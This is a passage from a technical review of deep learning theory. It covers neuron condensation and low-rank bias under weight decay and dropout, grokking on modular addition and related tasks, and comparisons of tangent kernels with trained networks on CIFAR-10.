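In the compression stage, the total amplitude has to fall from about 2.9 to about 0.4, the amount needed for the target. Decay alone shrinks amplitudes at rate 2λ and would take about 1/λ, or 10,000 steps. As the kernel shrinks, the mean squared error on the training points rises from about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, by the formula above and the final solution derived below, which is still small. A positive neuron keeps its size when q is −λ/2, but the lowest value of q starts at only about 13% of that. Once q reaches −λ/2 at the surviving neurons, their amplitudes stop shrinking and the kernel stabilises, whereas in the infinite-width limit of the previous section the kernel shrinks to zero.

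Xu and colleagues prove that, early in this stage, the kernel shrinks by a factor close to exp(−2λt) and the field grows by the inverse factor. The theorem assumes that

- no neuron switches on or off for any training input,
- the ratio |a|/r stays within fixed limits,
- the field and its slope are small compared with λ at every active neuron.

The field's minima also moved in the experiment, which multiplying the field by a constant can't cause. For right-facing neurons, the minimum corresponds to a kink very close to x = 0 with the average starting kernel, but the kink is at about x = 0.31 in the final solution.

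Neurons with positive output weights turn towards minima of q, and those with negative output weights turn towards maxima. They gather at isolated directions because q has a finite number of extrema. Each input is active for half of all angles, so the four inputs divide the circle of angles into eight arcs. Within an arc, the set of active inputs is fixed, and q is a piece of a sine wave with at most one smooth extremum. Extrema can also occur where arcs meet, so n inputs give at most 4n extrema, or 16 here.

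Near a minimum of depth R, a balanced positive neuron at angular distance δ follows

dδ/dt = −2R sin δ,

apart from any motion of the minimum itself. In the last stage R is about λ/2, so the distance shrinks at a rate of about λ, or by a factor of e every 10,000 steps. Over the 64,000 steps of this stage, a spread of 10 degrees would shrink to about 0.02 degrees. In the experiment, the angular spread of both main groups did fall roughly exponentially.

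### The cheapest fit

We can check whether the network ended near the function that weight decay selects. If the penalty left out the biases, many functions would share the smallest penalty. For instance, a network could have kinks at −s and s, for any s between 0 and 1/3, and subtract the constant 0.2(1/3 − s) so that the function still passes through the points. The penalty for each of these functions would be 0.4, the total change in slope.

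With penalised biases, a constant c costs |c|, because a neuron with w = 0 has to produce it from a and b alone. The cost becomes

0.4√(1 + s²) + 0.2(1/3 − s).

This is 0.467 at s = 0, where the function is 0.2|x| − 1/15, and falls steadily to 0.422 at s = 1/3, where the function is the target. The exact formula that Boursier and Flammarion prove for networks without a free linear term gives the same values. A curve that replaces the flat part with a parabola gives 0.441.

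No other fit has a total amplitude as small as the target's, at any width. The proof uses a weighted sum of the outputs at the four inputs, with weights 1.58, −2, −2 and 1.58. For a neuron with |a| = r = 1, this sum lies between −1 and 1. It reaches ±1 only for a right-facing neuron with its kink at 1/3 or a left-facing one with its kink at −1/3. For a network that fits the data, the sum is 1.58 × 4/15 ≈ 0.422, so the network's total amplitude is at least 0.422.

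With λ = 10⁻³, the minimiser of the penalised objective differs slightly from the target. It has two directions, with kinks at about ±0.31 and slopes of about 0.19, and its errors are −0.003 at x = ±1 and +0.004 at x = ±1/3. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' report that the final function closely approximates the target.

The kernel solution is also close to the target. Without decay, the function that fits the points with the starting kernel, averaged over random starts, dips to about −0.013 at x = 0, where the target is zero. An individual network also keeps part of its random initial output between the data points. Decay later removes that part, and the test error falls long after the training error. The next section examines this delay.

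The low test error depends on the choice of target, since 0.2|x| − 1/15 passes through the same four points. Had the labels come from that function, training would have been identical, but the network would have been wrong by about 0.07 at x = 0, half the size of the largest label. The experiment therefore shows that training can find the function that fits the data with the smallest weight decay penalty, but not that this function is generally the true one.

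### Other starting weights and targets

Xu and colleagues repeated the four-point experiment without weight decay. The network fitted the data just as quickly, but its neurons did not condense. They also tried much smaller starting weights, with a standard deviation of 0.005, again without decay. This network fitted more slowly but, like the network with decay, ended with two dominant groups of neurons.

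The two condensed networks differed in their low-amplitude neurons. In the network trained with weight decay, every active neuron joined a group, and one low-amplitude group formed near 90 degrees, where a neuron's output is constant over the data. The inactive neurons stayed scattered while their amplitudes vanished. In the network trained from small starting weights, some active low-amplitude neurons stayed scattered.

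Three further targets had kinks at −3/4, 0 and 3/4. One was convex, and the other two had a peak and a trough in opposite orders. Each time, the network first fitted the data with scattered neurons, and the neurons with appreciable amplitudes later formed narrow groups. However, there were more groups than neurons in the target, and the penalty introduced some bias into the final functions. Xu and colleagues state that their analysis does not establish that the condensation directions match those of the target.

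The theorems about condensation need stronger conditions than seem necessary in the experiments. They assume exactly balanced neurons and activation patterns that are fixed from some time onwards. The theorem on the spread of angles also requires the group to lie in a band around a minimum, and the band must stay within a single arc. In this experiment, the final direction for right-facing neurons is about −17.4 degrees and the nearest arc boundary is at −18.4 degrees. The theorem therefore covers only neurons already within about one degree of the minimum, provided that the minimum moves by less than about a degree per 10,000 steps. It explains the final tightening of a group better than it explains how scattered neurons first gather.

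### Small starting weights and dropout

The equation for θ also shows why small starting weights cause condensation even without weight decay. The network's output is then close to zero, so the errors stay close to −y until the neurons have grown. During this time, the lowest value of q on the four points is about −0.067, roughly 130 times the −λ/2 seen in the late stage with decay. Neurons turn at a speed that does not depend on their size, so they can turn in less than a hundred steps, before they contribute much to the output. With large starting weights, most of the error disappears within a few dozen steps, before the neurons have turned far.

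Other experiments show the same order of events. In an example from *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023), 50 small neurons turned towards one of two directions set by the data before they grew, and the loss fell in two sharp drops. *Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) maps how the scale of the starting weights separates a linear regime from a condensed one. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) reports that in a network of 1,000 tanh neurons fitted to tanh(x), the neurons gathered around two opposite directions, and did so more tightly when their starting weights were smaller.

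Neurons' early directions can differ from their final ones. On the four points, the errors −y give a field with a single minimum, at 90 degrees, so small neurons with positive output weights initially turn towards a constant function. They must separate later to form the two final groups.

Dropout also causes condensation when the starting weights are large. During training it sets each hidden neuron's output to zero with probability 1 − p and multiplies it by 1/p otherwise. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, show that for the squared loss and dropout on the last hidden layer, the average effect is to add the penalty

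((1 − p)/2np) Σᵢ Σₖ (neuron k's contribution to the output at xᵢ)².

Suppose two neurons are both active on the whole training set and together fit the labels. The sum of their squared contributions is smallest when each supplies half of the label at every input. With two inputs on a line, their weight vectors must then be parallel.

Unlike weight decay, the dropout penalty depends on how aligned neurons divide their total amplitude. Splitting a neuron into two identical halves cuts its penalty by half, so dropout favours many aligned neurons of equal size.

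Zhang and Xu prove that the penalty can break some of the ties between functions of one variable. Suppose a network fits the data perfectly, and two of its neurons face the same way and have different kinks between the same two neighbouring data points. Unless that interval is one of the outermost, an arbitrarily small change of the weights can lower the penalty and keep the perfect fit. The theorem allows a free linear term. It does not imply condensation on every data set, and none occurs with a single data point.

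In experiments, a tanh network of width 1,000 with large starting weights condensed with dropout but stayed near its starting weights without it. Switching to the dropout loss after the network had fitted the data also made it condense. Training with a batch size of two, which adds a different kind of noise, caused no significant condensation, so noise alone is not enough and the form of the penalty matters.

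### Condensation and low rank

Much of the literature describes the effect of weight decay on a layer in terms of the rank of its weight matrix, which is the number of linearly independent rows. If all the neurons point along k directions, the hidden weight matrix has rank at most k. But low rank does not imply few directions, because neurons scattered over every direction in a plane also give a matrix of rank two. In the four-point experiment, the matrix of weights and biases has rank two before and after training, so its rank does not reflect the condensation.

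*SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* (2022) predicts that smaller batches, larger learning rates and stronger decay all lower the rank, and that the effect requires decay. *Towards Better Generalization* (Chen, Yi and Yang, 2024) studies a two-layer ReLU network with biases, trained with SGD and weight decay on the squared loss. It proves that if the gradient of the penalised loss has norm at most ε on every batch of size B, the hidden weight matrix lies within 2Bε/λ of a rank-one matrix.

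The proof is short when ε is zero. Two batches that differ in one example must have the same gradient, so every example contributes the same matrix. This matrix has rank one because it is the product of a column vector and the input. Weight decay makes the weight matrix proportional to it.

However, equal contributions also require all inputs to be parallel, unless the contributions, and therefore the weight matrix, are zero. When ε is positive and two training inputs are orthogonal, the same argument limits the size of the whole matrix to about twice the distance in the theorem. The theorem therefore gives little information about the rank for most data with several input dimensions. The experiments by Chen, Yi and Yang are better evidence, since low rank appeared only with weight decay, in both regression and classification.

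Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, assume only that training has reached a stationary point of the penalised loss. For each layer, they divide the largest singular value of the weight matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This ratio is 1 for a rank-one matrix and smaller when the matrix has many singular values of similar size. They prove a lower bound on the average ratio across layers. The bound rises with λ, and for two layers it is √λ. In a network with a single output, the output layer has a ratio of 1 and contributes ½ to the average, so the bound is trivial unless λ exceeds ¼. In their experiments, the average rises with λ even in networks that misclassify many training examples.

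They also show a practical consequence. If two networks are trained with weight decay on data sets whose inputs are nearly orthogonal to each other, adding their weights gives one network that performs well on both tasks. Without decay, each network's random starting weights would disturb the other's predictions.

Attention layers, which determine how the tokens in a language model influence one another, depend on products of weight matrices. Among all pairs of factors that give the same product, the smallest possible value of half the sum of their squared entries equals the sum of the product's singular values. This is the matrix version of the balancing argument for a and w, and it means that weight decay favours products of low rank. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, find that weight decay substantially reduces the rank of these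 products, even when the model never sees the same data twice. The lower rank can harm language models, and Kobayashi and colleagues report advantages from setting the decay of attention layers separately.

The best strength of weight decay may also depend on what happens after pretraining. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained language models of up to four billion parameters with different values of λ and then trained them further on specific tasks. Values above the common default of 0.1 gave better results after the further training, in some cases even though they had raised the pretraining loss. On reasoning tasks, the best value was 1.0 for models with 20 training tokens per parameter and 0.3 for a model with 140. Han and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including the regularisation of attention matrices.

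Xu and colleagues looked for condensation as well as low rank in a small Transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer. Each input contained a number followed by two of four instruction tokens, and each instruction shifted the number by a fixed amount. Training covered 14 of the 16 ordered pairs of instructions. Two runs used the same data and starting weights, one without decay and the other with λ = 0.8 in AdamW, the version of Adam that applies decay separately from the gradient.

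With decay, the query and key matrices shrank, many of their rows aligned, and accuracy on the two excluded pairs was substantially higher. The comparison uses a single pair of runs, and the analysis for two-layer networks does not cover attention or normalisation layers, so it is unclear whether the alignment caused the better accuracy.

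## Modular addition and late generalisation

In the four-point run, the test error fell long after the training error. Researchers call this delay grokking, after the paper *Grokking*, in which Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it. They trained networks on small tables of arithmetic and other operations. Accuracy on the held-out entries rose from chance to perfect, in some cases well after the network had fitted the training entries. Networks with smaller training sets needed more training to generalise.

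The standard example is modular addition, where the answer for a and b is the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. With p = 97, the answer for 60 and 50 is 13. The full table has 97² = 9,409 entries, and the network trains on a random part of it. Each number is encoded as 96 zeros and a single one, so a pair gives 194 inputs. The network has 97 outputs, one for each possible answer, and predicts the answer with the largest output. In this encoding 12 is no closer to 13 than to 80, so the network has to learn the structure of addition from the table.

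In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 neurons on 40% of the table, using full-batch gradient descent with η = 0.002 and λ = 10⁻⁴. The loss was the cross-entropy, which extends the logistic loss to many classes. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, while test accuracy stayed close to 1%, the level of random guessing. At around ten million steps, test accuracy jumped to 100%. Decay alone would have left about 82% of each starting weight after one million steps and 14% after ten million. The jump therefore came at a training time of about 2/λ, when decay had removed most of the starting weights.

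### Why the early solution fails on new pairs

When a wide, fully connected network starts from independent random weights, relabelling the 97 symbols, for example by swapping 12 and 80 in every input, does not change its tangent kernel at the start of training. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that a kernel method with this symmetry cannot reach a small test error on modular addition unless it trains on at least a constant fraction of all possible examples, however large the modulus p is.

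They study the task with 97 outputs and also as a regression problem with one output, where the input is a triple (a, b, c) and the label is p if c is the right answer and 0 otherwise. There are p³ triples, and the average label is 1.

Counting dimensions, as for rotation-invariant kernels, shows why a kernel does badly. Once 1 is subtracted from every label, the labels average to zero over any one of the three numbers when the other two are fixed. Functions with this property form a space of (p − 1)³ dimensions, and a kernel that does not depend on the names of the symbols gives equal weight to every direction in it. A kernel predictor combines n functions, one for each training example, so on average over random training sets it captures at most a share n/(p − 1)³ of the variance of the labels. With 40% of the triples at p = 97, this bound is 41%, compared with the 40% captured by a look-up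 table that returns the label of each training example and 1 everywhere else.

This argument limits the squared error. Accuracy could be higher in principle, because a classifier only needs the right output to be the largest.

Fitting the training data is much easier. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that when the width of their network is of order p, up to logarithmic factors, kernel regression with its empirical tangent kernel fits about p² triples exactly. Their network has no biases, and its neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU.

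Outside the kernel regime, the same kind of network can compute the answer with small weights. The sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over k = 0, …, p − 1 equals p if c is the right answer and 0 otherwise, which is the regression label. Each cosine expands into products of sines and cosines of a and b, and squaring neurons can compute these products because (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv. The network needs eight neurons for each of the (p − 1)/2 distinct nonzero frequencies and one more for the constant term, a total of 4p − 3. No weight needs to exceed 1 in absolute value, whatever p is. According to Lyu and colleagues, researchers who reverse-engineered trained networks found that some compute trigonometric functions internally.

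Mohamadi and colleagues prove that any network of this type generalises from about 1/p of the triples if it is wider than 4p, fits the training triples exactly and keeps its largest weight small. For the version with p outputs, a network whose margin is large relative to its largest weight generalises from about p^(−1/3) of the pairs. At p = 97 these shares are roughly 1% and 22%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

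The norm in these theorems is the size of the largest weight, whereas weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights. Mohamadi and colleagues chose this norm because AdamW, the optimiser in most grokking experiments, tends to limit the largest weight. They used gradient descent with a small penalty on the largest weight to find networks that satisfy the bound in practice. Their theorems therefore show how much a bound on the largest weight can help, but not that ordinary weight decay would produce the same bound.

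The measured tangent kernel hardly changed until the network had fitted the training data, and then it changed drastically. Smaller starting weights narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy and eventually closed it.

### How long the kernel solution lasts

Lyu and colleagues prove that a network with large starting weights and weak decay first reaches a kernel solution and leaves it at a predictable time. Training is gradient flow from α times a fixed weight vector at which the network outputs zero. The output grows as the Lth power of the weights, so L = 2 for a two-layer network without biases. The penalty λ shrinks as a power of α. On the training data, the gradients at the starting weights must be linearly independent for regression and must separate the classes for classification. Then, for any constant c between 0 and 1, the following holds as α goes to infinity:

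- At time (1 − c)(log α)/λ, the network computes the kernel solution. With the squared loss this is the exact fit with the smallest kernel norm, and in classification it is the maximum-margin classifier for the starting tangent kernel, up to scale.
- At some time between (log α)/λ and (1 + c)(log α)/λ, the weights approach a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the exact fit with the smallest weight norm. In classification, their direction approaches one that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest normalised margin.

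The time of late generalisation depends on how far the weights have to turn to fit the labels. During the first phase, the weights are close to the fixed starting vector multiplied by s = αe^(−λt). If L = 2, a small relative change δ in the weights changes the output by an amount of order s²δ. At s = 100, a change of one part in ten thousand can fit labels of order one, so the features barely change. At s = 1, the weights have to turn substantially. The scale s reaches 1 at t = (log α)/λ, which is about 46,000 for α = 100 and λ = 10⁻⁴.

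In the infinite-width limit with NTK scaling, the kernel shrinks in the same way, but the features never change and the function eventually decays to zero. Here the network is finite, and its features start to change once s is no longer large.

The theorem requires the output to have continuous second derivatives with respect to the weights, which excludes ReLU and therefore the modular addition run above. Lyu and colleagues made this assumption for simplicity and suggest that a generalised derivative could remove it. The first-order conditions can also hold at points that are not the global optimum. The theorem guarantees a sharp transition only in the limit. With α = 100 and c = 0.1, s is 1.6 at the earlier time and 0.6 at the later one, so the theorem does not determine how abrupt the change is at this scale.

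On modular addition, the experiments showed the predicted trends. Raising α from 1 to 100 delayed the jump in test accuracy, and stronger decay made it happen earlier. However, decay above a small threshold eventually made training accuracy collapse.

A multiplication table gives a cleaner test, because the theory describes both solutions. Lyu and colleagues trained on 5% of the entries of a 97 × 97 table whose entry in row i and column j is ij/97². The model was a matrix UUᵀ − VVᵀ with trainable U and V. Its kernel solution matches the training entries and is zero everywhere else. Minimising the weight norm instead favours low-rank matrices, and the multiplication table has rank one. With α = 10, η = 0.1 and λ = 10⁻⁴, the training loss reached its minimum after about ten steps and the test loss fell after about a million. The formula (log α)/λ, divided by η to convert to steps, gives 230,000,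 which is the right order of magnitude.

### When test accuracy falls late

The second phase improves the predictions only if the true function suits the weight penalty better than it suits the kernel. Lyu and colleagues demonstrate this with the model f(x) = Σₖ (uₖ² − vₖ²)xₖ, which is linear in x. Its kernel solution is the classifier with the largest margin for a given Euclidean length of the coefficient vector. Weight decay on u and v instead in effect penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which favours classifiers that use few coordinates.

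In one experiment, the 256 training examples had labels that depended on three of 100,000 coordinates. Standard bounds suggest that the kernel solution needs on the order of 300,000 examples and the sparse solution on the order of 100. The model fitted the training data quickly but did poorly on new data for a long time before reaching 100% test accuracy.

In another experiment, a wide gap along a random direction separated the classes, so the right classifier used many coordinates. With 32 examples, test accuracy reached 100% early and later dropped to nearly 50%, the level of guessing. Lyu and colleagues call this "misgrokking". The two experiments used the same kind of training procedure but differed in their data.

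### Sliding along the set of perfect fits

A slow second phase can occur without large starting weights or a kernel solution, even in a single neuron without a bias. Suppose the neuron fits one example with input 1 and label 1, so any positive a and w with a·w = 1 give a perfect fit. If training first reaches a = 3 and w = 1/3, the squared weight norm is 9.11. Decay then moves the weights along the curve a·w = 1 towards a = w = 1, where the squared norm is 2. By the law for a² − w² from the previous section, the squared norm is about 2.33 after a further time of 1/λ. The function stays the same throughout, so the norm can fall without changing any predictions.

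Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove a general version for gradient flow as λ goes to zero. Over any fixed time interval, the weights follow the path they would take without decay, which typically ends at a perfect fit. At times of order 1/λ, they move along the set of perfect fits. Decay pulls every weight towards zero, the data loss cancels the part of this pull that would spoil the fit, and the rest moves the weights along the set in the direction that reduces their norm fastest. In the long run, the weights approach points that satisfy the first-order conditions for minimising the norm on the set. If this movement leads to a strict local minimum of the norm, training with a small λ ends close to that minimum.

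The theorem of Lyu and colleagues describes the two ends of this process under large initialisation. Boursier and colleagues describe the path between them from any starting scale. Their theorem requires a smooth loss, weights that stay bounded without decay, and that the weights that fit the data form a smooth surface. These conditions exclude ReLU. They also exclude classification problems that the network can solve perfectly, because the weights then grow without limit in the absence of decay, so the theorem does not cover modular addition with the cross-entropy loss. The theorem also describes only the weights, and whether predictions improve depends on how well small-norm weights match the true function.

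For ReLU networks, the evidence is an experiment. A network with 100 neurons was trained on ten one-dimensional inputs labelled by a target network with three neurons, with weight decay λ = 10⁻³ and large initial weights (variance 4). The training loss was almost zero by time 1, but the function still fitted poorly between the training points. By time 10⁵ the network had reached a solution with few kinks, a much smaller weight norm and a much lower test loss.

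Boursier and colleagues also apply the theorem to ordinary linear regression, where the features are fixed. Gradient flow from random weights fits the data but keeps the part of the starting weights that the data do not determine. Decay removes this part over a time of order 1/λ, so the test error can fall late. The same effect occurred in the four-point run, where decay removed the random initial output between the points. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a kernel-based method. Grokking can therefore have causes other than an escape from the kernel regime.

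### Grokking without weight decay

The idea that the size of the weights controls grokking predates these theorems. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, plotted the loss against the weight norm. The training loss was L-shaped, staying low once the norm was large enough, while the test loss was U-shaped, low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit the training data at once, but it predicts well only after its norm has fallen into the middle range. Guided by this, they induced grokking on images, language and molecules. Lyu and colleagues object that the norm alone cannot explain a classifier's accuracy, because a ReLU network whose output scales with its weights can represent the same classifiers at every norm.

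Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, give two examples of grokking without weight decay in which the weight norm rises during training. One is modular addition with p = 23. They trained a two-layer network with 100 neurons on 90% of the 529 pairs, using plain gradient descent on the squared loss, and its test loss still fell late. The test set has only about 53 pairs, but they saw the same curves for most other values of p.

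The other example has a target that depends on one hidden direction, f(x) = ½(β·x)². Each neuron in the network computes z + (ε/2)z² from its weighted input z, the output weights are fixed, and a factor α multiplies the network's output. In D dimensions, the starting kernel needs about D² examples to learn the target, while a network that turns its neurons towards β needs only about D. When trained on a number of examples between D and D², the network first fitted the data mostly with a linear function of the inputs, which its starting kernel favours. The test loss rose because the target has no linear part. After one to two thousand epochs, the neurons began to align with β and the test loss fell.

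Kumar and colleagues conclude that this kind of grokking needs an initial kernel that suits the labels poorly, a network that starts in the kernel regime, and a training set of intermediate size. With 50 examples the network never generalised, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 it generalised without delay. A larger α, which keeps the network in the kernel regime for longer, lengthened the delay, and a small α removed it. Changing α had the same effect on MNIST digits and on a one-layer Transformer.

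The accounts differ most clearly at λ = 0. In regression, the analysis by Boursier and colleagues implies that training stops at the first perfect fit, because without decay nothing moves the weights along the set of perfect fits. The transition time given by Lyu and colleagues, (log α)/λ, becomes infinite. Kumar and colleagues predict that the test loss can still fall late if the features keep changing after the training loss is low.

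Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay, yet both of Kumar and colleagues' examples of grokking without decay use the squared loss. The disagreement depends on what counts as fitting the data. Without decay, the weights stop moving once the training error is exactly zero, because the gradient is then zero. The late improvement in these examples must therefore happen while some training error remains, and Kumar and colleagues describe the early fit as imperfect.

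In classification, training keeps enlarging the margin even without weight decay (λ = 0). Grokking can therefore still occur, as Chizat and Bach had already observed on two-dimensional data, but it can take extremely long. Lyu and colleagues repeated their modular addition run without decay and divided the learning rate by the current loss to speed up the late phase. Test accuracy rose gradually from about 0% to 100% as the equivalent training time went from 10¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. With decay, test accuracy jumped after about ten million steps.

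Weight decay is therefore not necessary for grokking, but it can make it happen much earlier. Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay pushes a network out of the kernel regime, and they tested this on the Transformer. With α = 0.5 and a decay of 1, test loss fell long after training loss. A decay of 5 removed the delay, and making training lazier by raising α to 1.4 at the same decay restored it.

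Escape from the kernel regime does not explain every run either. The Transformer's training loss departed early from that of its linearised version, but the network still grokked later. Kumar and colleagues therefore call the escape a sufficient mechanism but not a necessary one. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that weight norm and grokking are widely correlated, but describes the causal relationship as unclear, and in some experiments generalisation improved while the norm was increasing rapidly. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that various forms of regularisation speed up grokking, and cites an earlier argument that regularisation is required. The examples at λ = 0 contradict that argument.

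### A bound for a broader class of networks

*A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin, September 2026) gives a condition for late generalisation that does not refer to the kernel regime. The condition covers deep residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input, trained by gradient descent on the squared loss.

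One analysis of grokking divides the input space into cells, one around each training point, and bounds the test error by the sum of three terms. The first measures how well the label at a training point represents the true function across its cell. The second is the training error, weighted by how much of the data falls into each cell. The third measures how much the network's output varies within a cell. In this framework, grokking occurs when the training error becomes small before the variation does.

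Weight decay shrinks the variation. When every layer scales regularly with its weights and inputs, which Wang and colleagues call approximate homogeneity, each step multiplies their bound on the variation by at most 1 − 2ηλ, until the bound reaches a remainder. If the remainder is small and the weights stay near the perfect fits for long enough, the variation falls by any chosen factor that the remainder allows. This again takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps, and the bound falls faster for later layers.

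The weak point is the remainder, part of which is the gradient of the training loss divided by λ. Wang and colleagues bound this part by a quantity of order η/λ, so the bound is useful only if the learning rate η is small compared with λ, which it was not in the modular addition run of Lyu and colleagues, where η/λ was 20. Wang and colleagues also assume that the perfect fits form a barrier between the starting weights and the region near zero, so that shrinking weights have to pass close to a perfect fit. Their result depends on how long the weights stay there.

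Other assumptions exclude most of the examples in this section. Each layer must be an analytic function, which rules out ReLU, and λ must be positive, which rules out the examples of Kumar and colleagues. The inputs must come from a continuous distribution, but a table of one-hot pairs is finite. Cells made of nearest neighbours would also work poorly for modular addition, because the nearest neighbours of a pair share one of its numbers and always have a different answer. Wang and colleagues describe their conclusions about grokking as qualitative and leave sharper estimates for particular tasks to later work.

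## Image classification on CIFAR-10

Unlike modular addition, classifying photographs has no known rule that a network should learn, and nobody can write down the function that minimises the weight decay objective on them. Researchers can still compute a kernel's predictions and compare their accuracy with that of a trained network. Many of these comparisons use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, where random guessing is right 10% of the time. The networks in these comparisons have more than two layers, so the formulas for the variation norm don't apply directly.

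### Three networks and their kernels

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, compared networks with the exact kernels of their infinitely wide versions. They trained on 45,000 images, tuned the settings on 5,000 and tested on 10,000. They used the squared loss, for which the kernel's prediction has a closed form. The comparison covers three ReLU architectures:

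- a fully connected network with three layers of 2,048 units,
- a convolutional network with eight layers of 512 channels, in which each filter applies the same weights to every 3 × 3 patch of the image, and the output layer has a separate weight for each position,
- the same convolutional network with pooling, which averages each channel over all positions before the output layer.

In the base case, Lee and colleagues trained each network by SGD with a small constant learning rate and no penalty until it fitted the data. They then changed one part of this setup at a time. They also trained linearised networks, which have finite width but fixed features. The table gives test accuracies in per cent for NTK scaling.

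| | Fully connected | Convolutional, no pooling | Convolutional, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 46.2 | 60.7 | 80.6 |
| With weight decay | 54.3 | 61.3 | 81.2 |
| With weight decay and early stopping | 54.3 | 75.9 | 81.2 |
| Average of 64 networks | 58.1 | 71.3 | 85.2 |
| Linearised network | 48.6 | 55.8 | about 70, not converged |
| Tangent kernel | 58.3 | 66.8 | 77.0 |
| Tangent kernel, whitened images | 59.7 | 69.8 | 83.2 |

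### Random starting weights

The kernel scores 12 points higher than a single fully connected network because its prediction corresponds to an average over all random starting weights. One linearised network scores 48.6%, but averaging the predictions of 64 gives 58.0%, almost the same as the kernel. Averaging has a similar effect on ordinary networks, so feature learning gives them no visible advantage on this task.

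Part of the randomness comes from the network's output before training. Subtracting this initial output raised the fully connected network's accuracy from 46.2% to 51.7%, which closed nearly half of its accuracy gap with the kernel.

A single convolutional network without pooling is also less accurate than its kernel, but an average of 64 such networks is 4.5 points more accurate than the kernel. An average of linearised networks reaches only 65.5%. Feature learning helps here, but the noise of a single training run hides the benefit.

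### Comparing images position by position

The two convolutional kernels differ in which parts of two images they compare. Without pooling, the output weights at different positions are independent random numbers. Averaging over them cancels every product of activations at different positions, so the kernel compares images only at matching positions. Weight sharing, the defining feature of a convolution, therefore has no effect on the infinitely wide network's predictions. If an object moves by a few pixels, the two images may have little similarity under this kernel.

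With pooling, the kernel compares all 1,024 positions in one image with all 1,024 in the other. This makes it much more accurate, but computing it for all of CIFAR-10 typically took about 1,200 GPU-hours.

A finite convolutional network without pooling can benefit from weight sharing, but apparently only far from the kernel regime. When Lee and colleagues shifted and cropped the test images, a wide convolutional network without pooling lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected network. A convolutional network with 128 channels and weight decay lost accuracy much more slowly. The two convolutional networks differ in both width and weight decay, so the test does not show which matters more.

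### Whitening the images

A single pooled network beats its kernel by 3.6 points, and whitening the input images removes most of this gap. Photographs vary a lot in some directions, such as overall brightness, and very little in others, such as fine detail. A fixed kernel fits the strongly varying directions first. Whitening rescales the directions to make their variances more equal, and a tunable constant prevents it from amplifying directions that are mostly noise.

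Whitening raised the pooled kernel's accuracy from 77.0% to 83.2% and the pooled network's from 80.6% to 83.8%. Lee and colleagues tuned the strength of the whitening on held-out images, which adapts the kernel to the task by hand. Training can partly do this for a network. With whitening, a single network is only slightly more accurate than the kernel, but an average of 64 networks is more accurate than either, even without whitening.

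Numerical problems can also make a pooled kernel look worse than it is. Its eigenvalues span a very wide range, so single-precision arithmetic becomes too inaccurate at about 10,000 images. This wide range also slows gradient descent, and the linearised pooled network had not reached 90% accuracy on its training set after more than ten million steps.

### What weight decay adds

Weight decay improves all three networks. The convolutional network with pooling outperforms its kernel even without decay, and the fully connected network gains 8 points but still performs worse than its kernel. Only the convolutional network without pooling overtakes its kernel, going from 6 points below it to 9 points above when decay is combined with early stopping. Lee and colleagues' table has no entry for early stopping alone, so it is unclear how much of this gain comes from decay.

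Some of the benefit probably does not come from selecting features, since an L2 penalty raised the accuracy of the fully connected linearised network from 48.6% to 51.7% even though its features are fixed. Decay can remove the random initial output, as in the four-point experiment, which would explain why it helps the fully connected network most.

The benefit of weight decay also depends on how the network's weights are scaled. In standard scaling, decay raised the fully connected network's accuracy only from 47.8% to 49.8%. Each weight in standard scaling equals the corresponding NTK weight divided by √n, where n is the number of inputs to its layer, so the same λ gives a penalty n times smaller. Lee and colleagues therefore multiplied the penalty on each layer by n, and the networks in standard scaling improved.

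Much of this improvement may come from stronger decay. Because a ReLU network can shrink one layer's weights and enlarge another's without changing its output, only the product of the layers' penalty strengths matters at the minimum of the penalised loss. In the fully connected network, n is 3,072 for the first layer and 2,048 for the others, so the new penalty is close to the old one with λ about 2,000 times larger. The largest λ in the original search was 10⁻³, which corresponds to about 5 × 10⁻⁷ in NTK scaling, so that search may not have reached the best value.

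Standard practice combines decay with large learning rates, early stopping and random crops and flips of the training images. With all of these, the three networks reached 69.4%, 85.6% and 86.7% accuracy. The best tangent kernels with whitening and the same crops and flips reached 61.5%, 70.5% and 83.7%, lower in every case. The kernels were at a disadvantage because a kernel matrix for all the altered images would be too large, so Lee and colleagues fitted 32 or 50 kernels to separately altered copies of the data and averaged the predictions.

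### Standard networks at their usual width

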